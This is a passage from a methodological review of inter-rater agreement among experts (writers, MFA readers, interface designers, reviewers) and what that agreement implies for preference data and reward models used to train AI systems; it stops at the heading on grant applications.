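Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, ran a retest closer to the work AI developers care about. Nine experts in language technology and IT scored machine-written business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size. About three months later, experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point, which suggests that the experts kept their general opinion but were unsure of the exact mark.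 Lin and colleagues don't give the number of scores, but eight scores would produce exactly these percentages (three unchanged, two lower, three higher), so the estimate may be very rough.

The researchers' retest doesn't particularly support their argument that disagreement between their experts often reflects legitimate diversity in professional judgement. If most scores change within three months, some of the difference between two experts must be noise. Measuring how much would require comparing how closely each expert agrees with their own earlier scores and how closely the experts agree with one another on the same proposals.

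A rater can also be fairly consistent despite a low rate of exact repetition. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person labelled the function of successive passages in ancient literary texts, in several separate runs. The labels from different runs agreed poorly, but in two of the texts the person often began the same function one passage earlier or later, 2.5 and 1.8 times as often as chance would predict. The runs went through much the same functions at slightly different points, which a measure that counts only exact matches treats as complete disagreement.

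### Looking for camps

A retest requires a second round of expert ratings, but looking for camps requires only one, as long as several raters judge many of the same items. After removing each item's average and each rater's severity, a researcher checks whether particular raters still agree with one another, and then whether the same raters agree on a fresh set of items. Noise would not produce the same groupings twice. Members of a camp in effect repeat one another's ratings, so this method can reveal a lasting preference that several raters share. A preference that belongs to only one rater can't be told apart from noise this way unless it follows some feature of the work, such as the amount of dialogue. In that case a model of that rater should predict their new choices better than a shared model does, as the personal models of designers did by 2.7 percentage points.

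Chew and colleagues looked for such alliances in *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset in which four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people judged all the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. Chew and colleagues estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in approvals. Differences in the judges' strictness contributed 1.16, differences between items 0.94, and particular pairings of annotator and judge 0.23. Differences between the annotators who wrote the answers contributed almost nothing (0.02).

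The researchers conclude that stable individual differences describe the data better than a single shared truth, but the figures only partly support this. By their own criterion, the variance from annotators and pairings should be much larger than the variance from items, and it is smaller. The largest individual difference is in how strict people are, not in what they value. The 16 pairings also include each person judging their own answers, so part of the pairing effect may come from people approving of their own reasoning.

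Another result from the same analysis is better evidence for lasting differences. On ambiguous items, annotators were far more likely to disagree with the consensus but less likely to reject their own answer later.

Camps of raters need not match obvious traits such as age or profession. *Who and What?* (2026) examines how the wording of texts and the characteristics of annotators affect labels, and concludes that much of the variation may come from individual reactions to particular items. A laboratory that only compares younger editors with older ones could miss a camp that includes some of each.

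### Expertise, information and outcomes

A laboratory can test for missing expertise by giving the same stories to students, working editors and veteran editors. If disagreement within the groups falls with each step up in experience, the less experienced raters may have lacked knowledge they needed. But practice can also make people more consistent, so each group should judge the stories twice. If raters' agreement with their own earlier judgments rises as much as their agreement with each other, practice has reduced the noise, and there's little sign that knowledge settled any differences. The laboratory also has to rank raters by training or experience, because ranking them by how often they agree with the consensus would guarantee that the higher-ranked groups disagreed less.

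The laboratory can also supply the missing knowledge by telling both editors about the folk tale and asking them to judge again, while a comparison group judges again without being told anything. The comparison group is essential because without it, the laboratory would credit the new information with changes that would have happened anyway. In Lin and colleagues' retest, 62.5% of the scores changed even though the researchers don't describe giving the raters any new information.

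*VariErr NLI* comes close to this test because its annotators read one another's explanations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original answers, 0.50 after the annotators dropped their own answers that they no longer accepted, and 0.69 after review by their peers. The rise to 0.50 suggests that some disagreement came from answers that the annotators would not defend. The rise to 0.69 is harder to interpret, because removing answers that peers reject increases agreement whether or not anyone has learned anything.

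Lin and colleagues offer indirect evidence about missing knowledge. They adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert, and its average accuracy was 33% to 36% for technical validity, market size and specificity but below 10% for competitive advantage, need validity and innovativeness. They attribute the gap to the outside knowledge and value judgements that the harder qualities require. Market size doesn't fit this explanation, since they also list it among the qualities that often depend on outside knowledge. The results show which qualities were hard for a model to predict, and these may differ from the ones the experts disagreed about.

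Asking experts for their reasons has worked badly as a way to tell these causes apart. When Lin and colleagues added an expert's stated criteria to the background they gave the model, its accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may have been rationalisations, though a larger model might have made better use of them. Outsiders have done no better at identifying the cause of disagreement. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that raters who are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other probably have differing perspectives, while low agreement of both kinds suggests ambiguous items or poor work. To check this, two postdoctoral researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. Their agreement with each other (kappa) ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and their categories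 did not explain the measured agreement rates.

A later outcome can settle a disagreement between experts, but only if it measures the quality they were judging. A story's sales also depend on its cover and its publisher's marketing, and an unpublished story has no sales. Outcomes are most useful where experts make a prediction, such as whether a research direction will work, and least useful where they judge a work for its own sake.

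### Why a stable preference can still be wrong

A retest can show that a preference lasts, but not that it should count. An editor who marks down stories with foreign names will probably do so again next month, and may form a camp with colleagues who share the habit. Chew and colleagues say their own method has this limit, because raters who share a shortcut, who learned from the same guidelines, or who differ in expertise can leave the same statistical pattern as raters with different but equally sound views.

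One test is to change only the feature suspected of influencing the verdict. If comparable editors prefer the story once its characters have English names, the verdict depended on the names. Someone still has to decide whether the feature should matter, which is easy for names but harder for length, because extra length can be padding in one story and substance in another.

A bias that every rater shares is even harder to find, because it causes no disagreement. In the variance split, it counts as shared quality, and it raises the agreement figures. Strict guidelines can introduce such a bias. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how a research team classified television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to reach high agreement. The resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime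 series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have agreed with.

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, used an outside expert to look for shared bias. Three trained people and five language models labelled messages from teachers to an AI tool, using a list of 72 codes. The overlap in labels was 0.52 among the people but only 0.30 between the people and the models, on a scale from 0 (no codes in common) to 1 (identical codes). A standard evaluation would have rated the models worse. An education researcher who had not taken part in the labelling then compared 855 pairs of label sets without knowing who or what had produced them. When the researcher clearly preferred one set in a pair that matched a person with a model, it was the person's 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

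For some codes, the outside expert disagreed with a reading that the three human raters shared. The raters agreed moderately well on when to apply the code for skills in English language arts, with an overlap of 0.48. But in disputed cases, the expert approved of the code 61% of the time when a model had applied it and 30% of the time when a person had. Liu and colleagues infer that the raters shared too narrow a reading. The raters may have picked it up in the three rounds of joint calibration they went through before they started. For other codes, the expert favored the human raters, approving of 86% of their disputed uses of "tiered scaffolding" (support matched to a pupil's level) and only 27% of the models'.

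These percentages come from few cases, with a median of 18 disputed pairs per code, and from only one expert. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the original coders. The expert's preferences could be as stable as the coders' and just as mistaken, so a stronger test would use several outside experts with different training.

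## How far expert readers agree about writing

Published figures on how well experts agree about writing differ mostly because some measure the reliability of a whole panel and others measure agreement between individual readers. Psychologists who study creativity report panel reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.90 for expert judges. Agreement between individual readers is lower. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found kappas of 0.41 to 0.67 among trained writers who compared passages of prose. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, found a typical correlation of 0.31 between two readers of student essays.

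### The consensual assessment technique

The high figures come from Amabile's consensual assessment technique. Several experts in a field independently score a set of works for creativity, without training, a rubric or a definition of creativity. They score the works relative to one another rather than against a fixed standard, and each work's average score is the measure of its creativity. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, liken this to the way most prize committees work.

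Kaufman and colleagues say reliability usually ranges from 0.80 to 0.90. We can run the Spearman-Brown formula backwards to estimate a single judge's reliability at each end of that range.

| Judges in the panel | Single-rater reliability if the panel reaches 0.80 | Single-rater reliability if the panel reaches 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

With ten judges, the usual range corresponds to a single-rater reliability of 0.29 to 0.47, which is no higher than the agreement in the studies that seemed to contradict it.

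In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, college students had ten minutes to write a short story titled "2305" or "Execution", and ten published writers scored the 203 stories that weren't blank. All ten judges had experience reading student work, and eight had a master's degree in creative writing or a doctorate in English. The reliability of their combined scores was 0.92, which implies about 0.55 for a single judge.

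The choice of stories may have raised the agreement. Kaufman and colleagues point out that a wider range of creativity is likely to raise reliability, and stories that students write in ten minutes probably vary more than the outputs of a single language model. At a reliability of 0.55, shared quality accounts for 55 of every 100 units of variance in one writer's scores. If a laboratory picked stories closer in quality, so that the 55 units fell by half and the other 45 stayed the same, the reliability would drop to 27.5 / 72.5 = 0.38, even though the writers' tastes and consistency had not changed.

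### The 1961 essay study

Diederich and colleagues asked 53 people to grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives, so many of them were not professional judges of writing. The researchers gave them no common standard because they wanted to see what happens when grading is uncontrolled. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% of the papers received seven, eight or all nine.

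Counting the different grades makes the disagreement look worse than it was, because each extra reader can raise the count but never lower it. The median correlation of 0.31 between readers is more informative. If we treat it as the single-rater reliability, the average of ten such readers would have a reliability of 0.82. Diederich and colleagues found their results disturbing, but creativity researchers would consider the same level of agreement good if it were reported for a panel of ten.

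The researchers also used factor analysis to look for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. They found a substantial core of agreement about which papers were good, but they also found five groups, which they called "schools of thought". These groups accounted for most of the systematic differences in grading standards. The researchers attributed more than half of the total variability to random error or to the preferences of individual readers.

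An earlier study had found weaker signs of such groups. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) analysed the grades that 20 readers gave to 38 essays. They found one large factor that reflected general agreement and three weak ones that suggested schools of thought. They warned that the three weak factors could be due to chance. Chance groupings are less likely with the later study's 300 papers.

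The five schools did not match the readers' professions. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, whereas lawyers, for example, would have agreed more with other lawyers if they had formed a school of their own. This may be because the English teachers' grades contained the least noise and the fewest personal preferences, since the attenuation formula implies that everyone will correlate best with readers like that. If so, it would be a first hint that expertise improves agreement.

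### Experts and lay readers on the same texts

If readers disagree because they lack expertise, experts should agree more than lay readers about the same texts. Kaufman and colleagues tested this by giving their 203 stories to 106 college students as well as to the ten writers. The panels were almost equally reliable, at 0.925 for the students and 0.924 for the writers, but there were more than ten times as many students. Ten students would have reached only 0.53. The implied reliability of a single rater is about 0.10 for a student and 0.55 for a writer.

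The students' scores differed from the writers' by more than random noise. The two groups' average scores correlated at 0.71. Correcting for the little noise left in both averages raises this to 0.71 / √(0.925 × 0.924) = 0.77, so even an unlimited number of students would not have reproduced the writers' ranking. For poems, an earlier study by the same group found a correlation of only 0.22 between students and experts. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller for stories because more people read fiction than poetry, which would mean the difference comes from experience.

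In a second comparison, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of about five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Expert judges scored the human stories 1.25 points higher for creativity on a five-point scale, while lay judges scored the machine-written stories 1.19 points higher. The lay judges correctly guessed whether a person or a machine had written a story 81% of the time, so they had not simply mistaken the machines for people.

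The experts also agreed with one another more than the lay judges did, with intraclass correlations of 0.62 to 0.90, depending on which quality they scored, compared with 0.43 to 0.71. The gap is moderate if these figures describe single judges, but wider if they describe averages across judges, because two experts and five lay judges scored each story. In that case, the single-judge figures would be about 0.45 to 0.82 for the experts and 0.13 to 0.33 for the lay judges.

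However, the "experts" were two psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing, so the study is weak evidence about professional editors. Much of their agreement may also have depended on whether a human or a machine wrote the story, since two judges who both disliked machine writing would give similar scores even if they agreed about little else. They correctly identified whether a human or a machine wrote a story 94% of the time, and the published averages imply that the difference between human and machine stories accounted for nearly half of the variation in their combined creativity scores.

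Each expert also scored all 431 stories, while the lay judges scored about 14 each on average. The machine stories were repetitive, and the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times. Someone who had read hundreds of them would notice this, but someone who had read seven might find each one original. The experts gave higher creativity scores mainly to stories that differed in meaning from others written for the same words. The lay judges gave such stories lower scores, and gave higher scores to stories that used a wider range of words. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that complex language looks creative to untrained readers. But the experts may have gained some of the knowledge that set them apart by reading all the stories during the experiment.

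Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon provide the best comparison of experts and lay readers. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and 516 other readers with college degrees. Both groups compared pairs of passages of up to 450 words, written in the style of 50 award-winning authors. In each pair, one passage was by an MFA writer and the other by a language model, and no MFA reader judged their own work. Some models received only instructions and sample passages, while others were further trained on the imitated author's complete works. Readers judged which passage was better written and, in a separate task, which was closer to the author's style. The table shows Fleiss' kappa within each group.

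| Model and question | MFA readers | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, writing quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Instructions only, closeness to the author's style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Trained on the author's books, writing quality | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Trained on the author's books, closeness to the author's style | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The MFA readers agreed with each other much more than the other readers did, on both questions and for both kinds of model. Three MFA readers judged each pair, and 19 of the other readers also judged each pair in which the model had only instructions. If we treat kappa as the reliability of a single rater, the three MFA readers' combined verdict on quality in those pairs would have a reliability of 0.68, higher than the 0.62 for the 19 other readers.

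When the models had only instructions, the published odds ratios imply that MFA readers chose the human passage for quality about 73% of the time, while the other readers chose the machine's about 57% of the time. After the extra training on an author's books, both groups preferred the machine's passages, the MFA readers 58% of the time and the others 70%. General hostility to machine writing therefore can't explain the experts' earlier preference for the human passages. Clichés, which the extra training reduced, seem to be part of the explanation. In the first set of passages, MFA readers tended to reject text that a detection program identified as machine-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this tendency. The other readers did not penalise such text.

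The 58% figure also helps to answer the doubt about the two psychology students. A kappa of 0.67 corresponds to agreement on about 84% of pairs. A general preference for machines or for people would produce far less agreement when neither side wins much more than half the time, so the MFA readers must have agreed about particular passages. On the other set of pairs, however, the same 28 people had reached a kappa of only 0.41.

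MFA readers received $75 for ten judgements of quality and $100 for ten judgements of style, while lay readers earned about $15 an hour on an online platform. This difference in pay is a possible confound, because haste could explain some of the low agreement among the lay readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected them to agree less because their tastes are diverse, and the figures fit either explanation.

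### Judging one quality at a time

Asking experts narrower questions might improve their agreement. In 2023, Tuhin Chakrabarty and another group of colleagues introduced the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, in which experts answer pass-or-fail questions about a story. They adapted it from a psychological test that divides creativity into originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) note in *CLIN* that model-written stories did much worse than professional ones on these questions.

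Narrower questions don't always improve agreement. When the MFA readers judged style, they had a passage by the original author for comparison, which gave them a more definite standard than they had for overall quality. They agreed more on style than on overall quality for one kind of model (0.58 against 0.41) but less for the other (0.54 against 0.67).

Raters asked about several qualities may not judge them separately. The two psychology students scored every story for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, and the four scores correlated with one another at 0.83 to 0.89. A laboratory that treated these scores as independent evidence would be counting much the same opinion four times.

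Modarres and colleagues had five people rate 200 short literary texts in Persian, many of them a single sentence, and found more separation among the six qualities rated. The highest correlation between any two was 0.58. The researchers also compared the people's average ratings with those of seven language models. For the texts by human authors, the correlation averaged 0.40 for originality but only 0.07 for attractiveness. They describe attractiveness as one of the more subjective qualities, but the low correlation doesn't establish this, because the models may have judged attractiveness badly, or the five people may have disagreed about it so much that no model could have predicted their average.

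People can agree about a quality even when language models handle it poorly. Spangher and colleagues studied concepts that models have difficulty conveying to one another and found moderate to high human agreement on 76% of those that seemed likely to remain too hard for the models. These concepts, such as a comedian's "comic voice", tended to involve identity and social groups. A model's poor performance is therefore weak evidence that a question has no shared answer.

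### Popular stories and edited paragraphs

Expert readers are expensive, so developers have looked for larger sources of judgements about writing. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from the discussion site Reddit, where users post and vote on them. It contains 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, matched 73% of the recorded preferences, and reward models trained on the pairs matched 78%.

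These preferences measure popularity among Reddit users. Anyone can vote, and someone who votes for one story may not have read the other. A story posted at a busy hour can collect more votes than a better one posted at night. Voters can also see how a story is doing before they vote, so their judgements lack the independence that the consensual assessment technique requires. A total of many votes may still be quite repeatable, as the average of 106 students was, which could make it easier to predict than one editor's choice. A score of 78% on such data is weak evidence of how often the model would agree with an editor.

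Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. They assumed that each edited version was better than the original, and they also used quality scores from 1 to 10 for the paragraphs before and after editing. Comparing a paragraph with its edited version is cleaner than comparing two unrelated stories, because both versions have the same subject and mostly the same words.

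The researchers tested the models on pairs from five existing datasets, four with expert judgements and one with votes by users of LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The best model averaged 74% across the five, but its results varied widely. It scored almost 100% on an expert dataset that compared human writing with machine writing, where a program built only to detect machine text scored 100%. It scored 73% on new pairs of edited and unedited paragraphs and 67% on pairs in which people had written both texts. On the LM Arena votes it scored 51%, about the same as guessing. The researchers suggest that these votes reflect broader and perhaps noisier judgements. Noise alone does not fully explain the score, because several general-purpose language models matched the votes 55% to 60% of the time. The votes therefore had some predictable pattern that the reward model had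 not learned from the edits.

To check the model against new expert judgements, the researchers used it to choose the best of up to 20 edited versions of a machine-written draft. Nine professional writers ranked the model's choice, a random edit and the original draft, with three writers judging each set. The model's choice had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. Most of the improvement therefore came from selecting among the edits rather than from editing alone.

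Overall, the model and the writers agreed on 66% of comparisons. Agreement rose with the difference between the model's scores, from 55% when two texts were within half a point to 80% when they were more than three points apart. A laboratory could therefore rely on the model when scores differ widely and send close cases to human readers. A rough estimate of the room for improvement assumes that the nine writers agreed with one another on 70% of comparisons, about the rate implied by the MFA readers' lower kappa for quality. Under that assumption, a perfect model would match a single writer between 70% and 82% of the time.

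In a later version, the researchers supplemented the expert ratings with scores based on authors' reputations rather than readers' judgements. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all labelled 10 out of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, all labelled 7.5. The retrained model gave passages by 50 award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, compared with 4.8 to 6.6 for passages that language models wrote from brief instructions. Chakrabarty and colleagues see this as evidence that the model generalises beyond the five authors. It may, but it was also trained on examples that gave award-winning authors full marks, so its ranking isn't independent evidence of what expert readers would prefer.

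### Why readers of writing disagree

Lack of expertise best explains much of the gap between lay readers and experts. In all three direct comparisons, the experts agreed with one another more than the lay readers did. Haste or inattention may have lowered agreement among the lay readers, but it would not explain why they leaned towards machine-written stories that the experts marked down, since careless answers would have pushed their average towards no preference. Another possibility is that lay readers enjoy different things, which a laboratory could test by having them read a hundred machine-written stories before they judge. If they then began to side with the experts, they had lacked experience, but if they still preferred the machine's stories, the difference would look more like taste.

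Experts also disagree with one another, and differences in expertise can't fully explain why. Even among the ten published writers, about 45% of the variance in one writer's scores wasn't shared with the others. Some of that variance probably reflects lasting differences in taste, since the 1961 readers fell into groups with different standards. The rest could be noise or individual preferences, and only a retest could separate the two.

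Shared training may also make experts seem to agree more than they do. All 28 MFA readers came from leading American writing programmes. A panel that included crime editors, or critics from other countries, might agree less even if its members knew just as much about fiction.

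## How far designers agree about interfaces

Designers comparing app screens seem to agree less than trained writers comparing passages of prose. The writing-programme readers in the previous section reached kappas of 0.41 to 0.67, while the 20 designers in *DesignPref* averaged 0.25. But the designers may have had the harder task, because language models had made both screens in each pair, while each pair of passages had one by a person and one by a machine.

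### The DesignPref study

Peng and colleagues used two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to produce four versions of each of 100 phone screens from written descriptions. This gave six pairs per description and 600 in all. Every designer judged all 600, choosing between "A much better", "A better", "B better" and "B much better", with no option for a tie. The researchers asked the designers to judge by their personal preferences about layout, colour and style. If both screens were flawed, the designers were to pick the one they would rather start fixing.

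Two designers agreed on the better screen 62.4% of the time, with an alpha of 0.248. When the answers also had to match in strength, agreement fell to 38.6% and alpha to 0.104.

The lower alpha understates how far the designers agreed on the strength of their preferences, because it counts "better" and "much better" as a complete disagreement. Peng, Bigham and Wu report an alpha of 0.265 in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) when the measure allows for the order of the four options. The designers also differed widely in how often they used "much". One applied it to about 1 pair in 600 and another to about 562 in 600.

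The 2026 paper almost certainly uses the same data as *DesignPref*. In both, 20 people judged 600 pairs made by the same two models, and 13 of them returned to write 1,378 explanations. The results also match to the last reported digit, including 72.11% agreement on forms. The two papers therefore count here as one study rather than a study and its replication, although the 2026 paper adds useful analyses.

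### Agreement by type of screen

Agreement varied considerably between types of screen. The table adds an approximate kappa for each group (twice the agreement rate, minus one) and a ceiling on how often a model could match a randomly chosen designer, based on the majority-choice bound. These two columns are calculations, not results from the study.

| Type of screen | Pairwise agreement | Approximate kappa | Possible ceiling |
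|---|---|---|---|
| Forms | 72% | 0.44 | 72% to 83% |
| Lists, phone diallers, search | 66% to 68% | 0.32 to 0.36 | 66% to 80% |
| Terms pages, cameras, media players, logins | 54% to 57% | 0.08 to 0.14 | 54% to 69% |

A model that matched designers on 65% of login screens could be close to perfect, while the same score on forms would leave a lot of room for improvement. The figures for single types are rough, however, because with 100 descriptions across 20 types, each type has only about five descriptions and 30 pairs.

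Peng and colleagues suggest that designers agree more about structured screens with one clear main action, and less about visually complex ones. Login screens don't fit this explanation well. They had some of the lowest agreement, yet Peng and colleagues' later paper describes a login screen as more constrained than a social media feed. Perhaps four versions of a login screen look so similar that none is clearly better. One finding that supports this is that designers used "much better" more often on the types of screen they agreed about more, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 20 types. This would make sense if the versions of those screens differed more in quality.

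### What the designers disagreed about

To find out why designers disagreed, Peng and colleagues took the 106 pairs on which the vote had split 10–10 or 11–9. Thirteen of the designers looked at these pairs again and wrote two or three sentences about each choice. GPT-5 then grouped the reasons into four recurring trade-offs:

- **Density.** Some designers wanted a short list of options, while others wanted more prices or support channels in one view.
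- **Style.** Some found light, neutral colours more trustworthy, while others thought dark or saturated ones looked more expensive.
- **Imagery.** On a screen for a Bible app, half the designers chose decorative pictures and half chose a plainer layout.
- **Number of actions.** Some wanted a camera screen with one obvious button, while others found such screens underpowered and wanted more modes and filters.

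These are plausible differences of taste, but GPT-5 would probably have described trade-offs even if there were none. For each pair, it received the reasons from both sides and described the main trade-off between them. Two people who had chosen at random could still give sensible reasons, and GPT-5 could still turn those into a trade-off. If all 20 designers had chosen at random throughout, about half of the 600 pairs would have split this evenly. Only 106 did, so the designers clearly shared some standards. But those standards helped least on these 106 pairs, so random choice is a real possibility there.

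A later analysis gives better evidence that the designers had consistent concerns. Peng and colleagues repeatedly split the screen descriptions into random halves and checked whether each person stressed the same things in both. People who stressed readability over visual polish in one half usually did so in the other (a correlation of 0.92), as did people who stressed simplicity over completeness (0.84). The correlations were lower for imagery (0.68) and for light or dark colours (0.53), which fewer people mentioned often enough to count.

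This analysis measures what people wrote rather than what they chose, so a designer who habitually praises "clean" screens would get a consistent score even if they chose for other reasons.

### Is it personal taste?

Peng and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to individual preference. Noise and lack of expertise could also have contributed, and the study did not include a blind retest.

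The designers may have worked quickly. The original paper gives about 90 minutes for the 600 comparisons, or nine seconds each. The 2026 paper gives 2.5 to 4 hours of active work, or 15 to 24 seconds each. Even 24 seconds is a short time to compare two full screens, and making 600 comparisons is tiring.

The second look at the 106 contested pairs is the closest thing to a retest, and people kept 92.7% of their choices. But they could see their earlier answers and had to explain them, which gave them a reason not to change, so the 7.3% they changed is probably a minimum for the noise on these pairs. Peng and colleagues also noticed that some designers switched their choices when the same or a similar comparison came up again. They suggest that a designer may attend to layout at one moment and colour at the next.

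Two designers disagreed on 37.6% of pairs, and a blind retest could show how much of that disagreement is noise. If designers repeated 80% of their own choices, 20 of those 37.6 points would be noise and 17.6 would be lasting differences.

A lack of expertise is hard to rule out as a cause of the disagreement because the two papers describe the raters differently. The first reports that every designer had at least a year of professional experience in interface design. The second reports that experience ranged from students who had taken an introductory course to people with design-related jobs. If the second description is right, some of the disagreement may be between beginners and practitioners, but the published figures combine all 20 raters.

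### What the personal models show

The most direct evidence of personal taste is that models each trained on one designer's choices scored 60.2% on new pairs, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on everyone's choices.

Peng and colleagues emphasise that the pooled model had 20 times as much data (7,200 judgements against 360). But the judgements covered the same 360 pairs of screens, so the extra data added more opinions about each pair and no new designs. Where designers disagreed, those opinions conflicted.

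The gap of 2.7 percentage points is about three more correct predictions per designer, out of 120. For one designer, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 4.5 points, so individual results mean little. Averaging over 20 designers reduces the error, but by less than 2,400 independent judgements would, because all the designers judged the same 120 pairs, drawn from only about 20 screen descriptions. A model that handled a few of those descriptions badly would be less accurate for many designers at once.

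The original paper gives no confidence interval for the gap. For a similar gap of 2.24 points between two prediction methods, Peng and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.54 to 3.79. If the uncertainty here is about the same, the personal models' advantage is probably real but could be as small as one point. Four larger models also did better when the researchers gave them personal rather than pooled data as examples, though only by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

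The personal models' 2.7-point lead over the pooled model may come partly from luck or tuning, because a small change in training added about 3 points to their score. They reached 60.2% only when their training took account of how strongly the designer preferred the winner. Without this, they scored 57.2%, slightly below the pooled model, which did use strength. The change only made the required difference between the two screens' scores 1.1 times as large for pairs marked "much better".

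The later paper also allows a tighter estimate of the ceiling for a model without personal information. Designers' "better" choices matched the majority 66.9% of the time and their "much better" choices 77.7%. The average, weighted by how often designers used each, is 69.5%. A model that always named the majority choice would therefore match these designers about 70% of the time, though the exact value depends on how the researchers counted even splits. The earlier estimate only placed the ceiling between 64.3% and 76.7%.

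The personal models score about ten points lower than the majority-choice model would, even though they had information it would lack. Most of their shortfall therefore comes from failing to learn what designers have in common. GPT-5 scored 57.7% with no examples of the designers' choices, about the same as the pooled model, so training on pooled choices gave little advantage over a general-purpose model in predicting what these designers would choose.

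In the 2026 paper, Peng and colleagues improved on both results with a different method. It predicts a new person's choice by combining earlier raters' verdicts on similar pairs, giving more weight to raters who resemble that person. Without any answers from the new person, its accuracy was about 61%, slightly higher than that of the personal models in the first paper. Eight answers raised this to about 62%. If designers fell into a few distinct groups, eight well-chosen questions should have helped more, although eight answers may be too few if each one is noisy.

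Peng and colleagues then used the method to choose among newly generated screens for 12 new participants. Its choices won about 60% of their comparisons and did better than choices based on the participants' written descriptions of their taste. This doesn't show how much the personal answers contributed, because the method also drew on what the earlier 20 people liked. In the tests on existing data, the personal answers added only about one point.

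### How the form of feedback changes agreement

Designers spend little of their working time on tasks like choosing between two finished screens. For *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked 21 designers at a large technology company, with experience ranging from two years to more than 30, how they spent their working time. The designers reported spending 9% of it on tasks like ranking and 33% on revising designs. Jason Wu also worked on *DesignPref*, so the two studies are not fully independent, but they used different designers and screens.

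Each designer spent about ten minutes on each of four kinds of feedback: ranking two screens, writing comments on a screen, marking up a screenshot with notes, and revising a screen in design software. The researchers turned all the feedback into pairs of screens, each with a recorded winner. For comments and marked-up screenshots, a language model changed the screen's code as the designer had suggested, and the changed version counted as the winner. Six of the researchers then chose the better screen in a sample of pairs, without knowing which screen was the recorded winner or which kind of feedback the pair came from.

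| Form of feedback | Screens in each pair | Number collected | Agreement with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Two generated screens | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Comments | Original and a model's revision | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketches | Original and a model's revision | 181 | 63.6% |
| Direct revisions | Original and the designer's revision | 64 | 76.1% |

These figures measure agreement between designers and researchers, so they are not directly comparable with the 62.4% agreement among designers in *DesignPref*. They also rest on only 695 ratings. If these were spread evenly over the four forms, each percentage would have a standard error of nearly four points. The difference between comments and sketches could easily be chance, but the difference between rankings and revisions is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

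Wu and colleagues conclude that giving designers more control produces cleaner data. That may be true for training a model, but the higher agreement doesn't mean that designers' tastes converge when they revise, because the four forms produce different kinds of pairs. A designer who revises a screen tries to fix its faults, so the later version will usually be better, and most observers will see that. The same applies to the edited paragraphs in the previous section. In the ranking task, both screens came from the same model, and the researchers had already used an automatic scorer to discard the worst three-quarters. The designers had to choose between screens with no obvious faults, which probably explains much of the chance-level agreement.

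Revisions can also hide disagreement. Wu and colleagues describe a checkout screen on which the total price is hard to find. One designer might highlight the price in colour, while another might move it to an emptier part of the screen. Each revision counts as better than the original, so the two judgments in the data are compatible even if each designer would reject the other's solution. Wu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a model can learn several good solutions instead of one. To find out whether the designers agree, someone would have to ask them to compare the two revised screens.

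Wu and colleagues point to an earlier study in which designers compared pairs of screens using a shared written rubric and still agreed poorly. They suspect that such rating tasks are too rigid for design, where designers often choose between two screens with different flaws.

The form of feedback also affected the models trained on it. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of pairs, then used it to train a model that writes interface code. The version based on 181 sketches did best, and the one based on 1,063 rankings did worst, slightly below the model they had started from. However, six members of the research team judged these results too. The team preferred the models trained on sketches and revisions, the kinds of feedback it had agreed with more often. This could reflect better data or the team's own taste, and only outside judges could tell which.

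## How far reviewers agree about research proposals and papers

Grant agencies and conferences decide what to fund or publish on the advice of a few expert reviewers, and several studies have checked such decisions by giving the same work to a second set of reviewers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did this in 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*) and again in 2021 (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewers seem to agree even less about research proposals, but some of that low agreement comes from which proposals the studies used.

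### Grant applications

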